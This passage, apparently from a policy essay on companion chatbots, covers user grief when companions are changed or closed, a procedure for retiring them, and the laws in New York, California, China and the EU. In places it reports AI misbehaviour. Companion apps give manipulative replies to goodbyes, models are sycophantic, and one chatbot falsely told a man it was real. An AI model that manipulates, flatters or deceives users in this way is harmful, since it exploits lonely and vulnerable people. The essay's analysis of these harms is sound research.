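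Character.AI and Replika have a harder choice, because continuing relationships are much of what they sell. In late 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, which avoids deciding how a companion should talk to them. For adults, the products' behaviour is a better guide to the companies' choices than any policy. When De Freitas and colleagues tested how apps respond to users saying goodbye, both apps often gave manipulative replies. The well-being app Flourish gave none, so a companion can work without such replies.

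### Objections

*A referral can feel like rejection.* Someone who finally admits how bad things are and is given a phone number may conclude that even the chatbot wants to be rid of him. This is a good reason not to refer people early, vaguely or in place of a reply. The companion can first respond to what he said, then ask whether he would like to tell anyone else and make clear that he can keep talking either way. It should also ask whether he already has help. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, 22% of people mentioned turning to other support, such as family, professionals or websites.

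Some people have nobody safe to turn to. Anthropic found users who had come to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A teenager whose father is violent could be in danger if a chatbot persuades him to talk things over at home. So the companion should ask a question such as "Has anyone been good to you lately?" and accept that the answer may be no. It can then suggest a helpline, or something undemanding like a weekly class where nobody expects him to talk about himself. Finding other support may take months, and meanwhile the companion may be the best support he has. Withholding it to make him seek out people would be cruel, and there is no evidence that it would work.

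*Adults may choose a relationship with an AI.* Some clearly value one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, users tried to keep a version of it running from their own computers (Fortune, 2026). A woman who has had two bad marriages and prefers an AI boyfriend may understand the drawbacks, and an app that keeps asking about her friends treats her like a child.

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) take the opposite view in *Tool or Companion?*, arguing that conversational AI should support human systems and not substitute for relationships, partly because the user confides and the model risks nothing in return. This differs from a human relationship, but a user may know that and want the relationship with the AI anyway. The harder problem is that months with a companion may have changed what the user wants.

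Under the standard of reflective endorsement, a workable design encourages human contact by default but lets an adult turn the suggestions off, preferably at a quiet moment rather than during a conversation. Every few months, the app shows her how much she has used it and asks whether she is still content. She can't turn off honesty about what the AI is or the response to a suicidal crisis, and the company can't treat her choice as permission to pressure her into staying. OpenAI's rule is stricter because no user can opt into a relationship that undermines their wish for human company. But the Model Spec doesn't forbid affection. In its example of a user developing romantic feelings, the assistant replies that this is okay if the feelings don't harm the user's relationships or make them withdraw from what matters to them.

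*Coldness has drawbacks too.* People in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the cold models less engaging but were about as likely to say goodbye to them as to the warm ones, so coldness did not reliably prevent attachment. A lonely person who finds an app chilly can also download a friendlier but worse-designed one. The replies recommended here are meant to be warm, but the widower's companion should not suggest that its warmth depends on his staying or that other people have less to give him.

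## Changing or closing a companion that people are attached to

Suppose the widower's app now does everything right, and he is back at his Thursday card game. Then the company replaces the model behind his companion or runs out of money, and one evening he finds the companion changed or gone. People can suffer from losing a product as well as from using it, so a company should plan an update, an age limit or a closure as carefully as a launch.

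### Soulmate and Replika

The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Its users realised it was in trouble only a few days before they lost access, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most respondents described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. They knew the companion was not a real person, but some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Most tried to save its persona and recreate it on another platform. Banks recruited people through an online forum, so the study can't show how many users hardly minded.

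On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for everyone, including paying adults in other countries, without warning them. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied, "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

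*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used language models to compare the tone of 12,793 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from the weeks before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms, such as "I want to die" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
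| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

People posted four times as often, so the share of negative posts matters more than the number. That share rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal probably caused the increase. However, the classifier overstated sadness. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

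### GPT-4o and Character.AI

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that the company then set 13 February 2026 as the final date for GPT-4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that people grieved for the model much as they would for a dead friend.

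De Freitas later compared the two cases. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on Replika's. The earlier Replika study started from about 25%, so the size of Replika's rise depends on the method. The reaction on ChatGPT forums may have been smaller because OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika had given no warning. But more Replika users had come for a relationship, which could also explain the difference. Publicity for a new model also doesn't necessarily tell people that they are about to lose the old one.

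There is less evidence about Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Their posts show that the ban distressed some people, but not how many, or whether those people were better off a few months later.

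Character.AI's adult users may now lose their companions too. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American firm keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the app was still running but would close if no buyer offered to continue it. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, which include lawsuits over harm to minors. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that by late November a bidder had offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The offer depended on transferring those histories without asking users again. Users may therefore have to decide whether to save or delete their conversations before they know if their companions will survive.

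### What users seem to mourn

After both the Replika and the GPT-5 updates, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", although the product still worked. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. To test this, they asked 320 AI companion users to imagine an update. Some read that the companion would think and act as before, and others that it would turn cold and reject their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could restore the original. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale.

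| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with the option to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

A second experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. One group imagined a companion that understood language much better. Another imagined one so capable that it was in love with more than 600 other users at the same time.

| Imagined update | Feels like a different companion | Mourning |
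|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language better | 46 | 21 |
| Also loves hundreds of others | 57 | 40 |

An update that improved the companion's language made it seem considerably different but caused little mourning. People apparently mourn when a change in the companion's identity also damages the relationship. The researchers' statistical analysis supports the explanation that an update leads people to mourn by making them feel that the companion's identity has been lost. But participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other, and they only imagined the loss.

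This account helps explain why saved conversations often fail to bring a companion back. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on moral character and personality than on memories when judging whether someone was still the same person. A chat history preserves the companion's memories, but its personality depends largely on the model.

*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents this on a national scale. In mid-2026, around the time new national rules took effect, three large Chinese services removed the companions users had created.

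| Service | Companions removed | What users could save |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Copies and screenshots made beforehand |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July (notices differ) | Copies, screenshots or an export, before the closure |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Records remained open for viewing and saving until 15 October |

Yuan and colleagues read 89 posts on the social network RedNote about the withdrawals, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some people rebuilt a companion elsewhere and felt it had returned. Others found that the new version invented events or used the old loving words without warmth, and one said it was like losing a lover a second time. The posts can't show which outcome was more common.

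### Whether to offer a way back

In the imagined update, the option to restore the old companion reduced mourning by 12 points. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts and found a drawback to believing that a loss is reversible. Many people saw the companion as separate from the company, still intact but trapped behind a safety filter, and kept trying to rescue it. One person repeatedly loaded old letters and conversations into a chatbot, knowing the attempt would fail, and felt addicted to the cycle.

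People who saw the loss as final, or who had ended the relationship themselves, more often looked back on it and moved on. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the paper's summary table also lists repeated repair attempts for permanent losses, and people who want a fix have more reason to keep posting than people who have accepted the loss.

Both findings make sense if people benefit from a real chance to get a companion back but are harmed by false hope of it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and retired it about six months later, so users who were attached to it lost it twice. A company should offer to restore an old version only if it can keep that version running, and should say for how long. Otherwise it should say plainly that the removal is permanent.

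### A procedure for changing or closing a companion

The steps below follow from these cases. Researchers have tested whether the option to restore reduces grief, but only with imagined updates. No experiment seems to have tested whether the other steps do.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial | Asks volunteers to try the new version and rate whether it is still the same companion | The rating exists, but this use of it is untested |
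| 2. Notice | Says what will end, when, why, and whether the decision is final | Untested |
| 3. Gradual change | Stops new sign-ups, then lets each user choose a date within a set period | Untested |
| 4. Export | Supplies conversations, memories and character settings, and keeps the records readable for some months | In use, with mixed reports of whether the companion "returns" |
| 5. Goodbye | Offers a last conversation that users can skip | Many people accept, but nobody has shown that it helps |
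| 6. Support | Gives access to trained people and helplines | Untested |
| 7. Checks afterwards | Asks users how they are after a week, a month and six months | Untested |

For the widower, the notice could read: "Your companion will stop on 31 May, and we won't be able to bring it back. You can save your conversations now, and read them here until the end of August." Three months is a guess at how long people need to save what they want and find other company. A longer period might prolong the dread. In the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots, separation distress rose most in the final week. Companies also shouldn't announce every minor fix as a loss. In the first imagined update, people whose companion had not changed mourned more when they read that they could restore it, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

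A company could use steering vectors to make a companion slightly less intimate each week, but it should explain the schedule first. A user who doesn't know about the plan may feel that a partner is losing interest, which is close to the scenario that people mourned most. If the company staggers the closing dates and assigns them at random, it can also do research by comparing people who have already lost the companion with similar people who will lose it in two months.

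In the last conversation, the companion should be honest and should not beg. Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew prototypes of such endings, in which the companion is a cloud that users expect to disperse. The companion suggests ending the relationship after the user has, for example, contacted a friend. It also tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". The prototypes are meant to start discussion among developers and have not been tested.

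Support matters most for people who have nobody to tell. The site a11y-paradise summarises a case study by Hollis of an autistic woman whose Replika companion lost its memory, manner of speaking and relationship status in an update. She tried not to cry in front of her husband. She couldn't bring herself to delete the companion, so she kept paying for two subscriptions. A company should stop charging people when it withdraws what they paid for, and shouldn't make them delete the companion to get their money back. After Replika's change, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention helplines. A company should have staff ready to do this before such a change takes effect.

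Children need an adult to explain what is happening when a companion changes or closes. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes videos of distraught children mourning Moxie, a social robot for five- to ten-year-olds. If a product is for young children, the company should tell their parents first. A teenager who reaches an age limit may have hidden the companion from his parents, so the company should notify him directly and give him a way to reach a trained person.

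Follow-up checks on users should include people who have closed their accounts, and should cover sleep, loneliness and time with others. The Reddit data on Replika ended after 26 days, when negative posts were still more common than before the change, so they can't show how long the distress lasted.

All of this costs money, and a company that is closing has little. While it is still profitable, a company could set aside enough to pay for a few months of read-only access and support staff. If it may sell users' records, it should also let users delete theirs first.

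### When distress becomes a reason never to change anything

Users' grief is real, but a company could use it to justify not fixing a product that harms them. The more dependent an app makes people, the more they will suffer when it changes, so this defence will look strongest for the most harmful companions.

Users' distress at losing a product shows that losing it harms them, but it doesn't show that keeping it is good for them. Suppose an app has 10,000 attached users and gains 500 a month. Closing it would give each of them two months of bad sleep, or 20,000 user-months in total. Keeping it open causes bad sleep for one attached user in ten, which is 1,000 user-months in the first month and slightly more in each month after that. After 15 months, keeping the app open will have caused about as much bad sleep as closing it at the start would have. Closing it then would cause another 35,000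 user-months, because 7,500 more people will have become attached. If good planning, with notice and support, halved the bad sleep caused by closing, closing today would cause only 10,000 user-months.

The sum leaves out the good the app does, which for some people is a lot. Several of the Chinese users argued that people turn to AI because they have no other support, so removing it leaves them with less. Some would accept restrictions if they could keep an established companion, and one gave verification and reasonable charges as examples. This is a good argument for changing only what is needed to remove the harm. Some Chinese companion apps restricted minors' access instead of closing. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, removing a companion's facial expressions changed its perceived identity less than making it cold did, so a developer should try to keep the personality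 and remove only the harmful behaviour.

That may be difficult when the harmful behaviour is part of what people love. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model before it, so we can't tell from the protests whether users missed the warmth or the flattery. A developer could test this by giving some volunteers a version that is equally warm but disagrees with them more.

Replika restored the old version only for existing users. This compromise keeps new people from becoming attached to that version without taking it away from those who already are. It suits a feature that is unwise for newcomers but does little harm to adults who chose it. It works poorly for a product that makes people dependent, because such a product probably harms its long-standing users most.

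The order of the steps should depend on urgency. If a companion is encouraging users to hurt themselves, the company should stop that behaviour the same day and provide the explanation, the export and the support afterwards. If the harm is slow, such as evenings lost to the app, giving three months' notice adds little harm by comparison. In both cases, users' distress is a reason to plan the change well, and the company should set the date before protests start.

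## Legal duties for companion chatbots and whether they address dependence

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary, but companies that run companion chatbots now have some legal duties. American laws mainly require them to tell users that the companion isn't human and to respond to talk of suicide. China also forbids companies from making users emotionally dependent.

### New York and California

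New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions that go beyond what the user raised, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service bots, as well as systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The law therefore covers the widower's app, but it may not cover a general assistant that someone confides in every night.

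Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires the operator to make reasonable efforts to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

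The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses and meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could well fit that definition. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

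This law protects minors more than adults. The operator has to tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. For users of every age, the operator must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes crisis referrals, and must publish the details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. These duties may change, since LegiScan's *CA SB300* shows an amending bill before an Assembly committee in July 2026.

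From 1 July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count may mean that many users are suicidal or that the company's detector goes off too easily. The reports will be almost no help in measuring dependence, since they won't cover users' hours of use, failed attempts to stop or time spent with other people.

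### China

China published a draft at the end of 2025 that targeted addiction and other psychological harms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. The final rules came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports the date). They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese, in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). These are the duties that bear most directly on dependence:

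- A provider must not pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- It must not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- If it finds signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user prominently that the replies come from an AI.
- It must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.
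- When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation.
- It must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
- It must announce a closure in advance if it can.

Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the two-hour reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to all users.

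The draft of China's AI companion rules required providers to assess how dependent their users were. The final version only specifies what providers must do when they find dependence, and it neither defines excessive dependence nor gives a method for detecting it. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. As Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out, emotional dependence is not one of the eight areas the assessment covers. A company could therefore pass without checking whether its users had become dependent.

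The largest fine under the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, the same amount New York can seek for two days of violations. Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

The first result was that three large services removed user-created companions. Just Security reports that ByteDance directed users of one of these services, Doubao, to Maoxiang, another companion app it owns. So some users may have just switched from one companion to another. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers, but a teenager can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone number.

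### The European Union and other American measures

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) questions whether a single notice is enough for products built around long, intimate conversations, and recommends classifying companion chatbots as high-risk, which would bring stricter duties. It is unclear how the Act classifies them now. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that they might count as emotion recognition systems, though text-only companions probably would not, because that category covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice.

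Article 5 of the same Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to an extreme companion chatbot, though a regulator would have to show the harm. The European Commission's research centre began studying young people's use of chatbots in July 2026, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026).

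In the United States, new laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security reports that they restrict some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they evaluate and limit harm from companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to any rule, settlement or enforcement action.

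The New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would go much further for minors. It would bar chatbots from flattering them, claiming human emotions, encouraging them to isolate themselves, or using personal information from an earlier session. The last restriction shows how hard such rules are to write, because it would stop a chatbot from exploiting what a lonely teenager told it last week but also from noticing that he has missed football four weeks running. If the bill passes, it will take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

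### How the rules compare

| | New York | California | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | At the start, then every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Always, and again on signs of dependence | Unless obvious |
| Breaks | None | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Time reminder every two hours for everyone | None |
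| Crisis referral | To a crisis service | To a crisis service | Help from the provider, which also contacts a guardian or emergency contact if life is at risk | No specific duty |
| Limits on manipulative design | None | None, apart from sexual content for known minors | No inducing dependence, manipulating users or obstructing exit | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| Detecting dependence | None | None | Must warn users when it finds signs, but no method is set | None |
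| Reporting | None | Crisis referrals and protocols, yearly from July 2027 | Safety assessments | None specific to companions |

The invented audit of the widower's app found four clear faults: complaints about his absence, flattery, bedtime hints, and staff bonuses for return visits. New York's and California's companion laws forbid none of them. In China, the bedtime hints would probably break the rule on leaving, and the flattery and complaints would be illegal if they induced dependence. The bonuses might be legal everywhere. An operator that wants to avoid capturing its users must do considerably more than American law requires.

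### Lawsuits over harm to minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. She argued that the app was a defective product, designed to hook children and lacking adequate protection for them. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

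In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She let Garcia treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury has decided whether the app's design caused the death, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Character Technologies announced in October 2026 that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, so anyone who sues it later may also recover little money.

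Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, notes early reports that he had used ChatGPT as a "suicide coach". According to Just Security, his death has shaped how American lawmakers think about chatbots, which helps explain why their laws focus on suicide and minors.

Lawsuits work better for a death than for gradual dependence. A man who loses his friends over three years would find it hard to prove when the injury happened or that a chatbot caused it. He also couldn't sue under SB 243 if the operator had followed the law, which allows damages only for violations.

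### Do reminders and breaks help?

The case for reminders is that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they keep in mind that it can't feel anything. Some users are deceived. Luria mentions a man with a cognitive impairment who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. A clear, timely notice might have stopped him.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may fail or do harm when people have knowingly chosen a chatbot for company. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning, from an opinion paper published in February 2026:

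1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the companion isn't human, and they become attached anyway.
2. Many confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. A reminder may encourage them to confide more, and confiding strengthens attachment.
3. An isolated person may feel more alone on being told that their only source of support isn't a person.
4. In the worst case, someone may want to leave this reality to join the companion. One young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message.

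The first point has good support. Soulmate's users knew their companions weren't real people and still grieved for them. A line above Setzer's chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up. The other points are more speculative, because nobody seems to have tested whether reminders make isolated people confide more or feel worse. WUWM (2026) also reports the concern that a chatbot conversation lacks the legal protection of one with a doctor or lawyer. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders, but want research on when to send or pause them.

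Two large experiments support the view that simply reminding people a chatbot is AI does very little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt or whether they wanted to use it again.

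A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to return (d = −0.15). But they felt just as understood, and they were not detectably more willing to repair the conflict. The confidence interval for willingness ran from −0.05 to 0.17 standard deviations, so a small benefit is still possible.

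Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels on 1,500 UK adults in the week before Article 50 began to apply. A chatbot tried to persuade each person to support a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The prominent label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

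A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim of persuading them. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. A companion app could similarly tell users, "We earn more when you talk for longer, and this message is meant to bring you back." This might work better than a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, though flattery still worked despite a fairly explicit warning in the other experiment. A companion's appeal is probably closer to flattery than to political argument, because it comes largely from users feeling understood. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that such disclosures may lose their effect with repetition and that companies could make misleading ones, so regulators would need to audit them.

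Neither experiment tested people who were attached to a companion chatbot, and both used a single conversation. They give good reason to doubt that a label will prevent dependence, but they can't show how 365 notices a year affect a lonely person. Reminders can still help someone who is confused about what he is talking to, so it is reasonable to give the notice at the start and whenever the user seems to have forgotten that the companion is an AI. Where the law also requires a notice every three hours, the operator can at least word it kindly.

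There seems to be even less evidence on break reminders, and the thresholds miss many people at risk. The man with five virtual lovers talked to them for about two hours a day and was sleeping badly. In New York he would get only the opening notice, because he would not reach the three-hour threshold for a reminder. In California he would get no break reminder however long he talked, because he is an adult. Neither state's law defines a continuing interaction, so it is unclear whether closing the app for ten minutes restarts the three-hour count.

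### Lost skill

None of these rules on reminders or crises tracks whether users lose skills, and many of the tools most likely to cause that loss are exempt. China exempts work assistants and educational services without continuing emotional interaction, while New York and California exempt many productivity tools. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves. Ruth's chatbot could comply with every rule in the table while she copied out all ten solutions, so her teacher would still have to test her without it.
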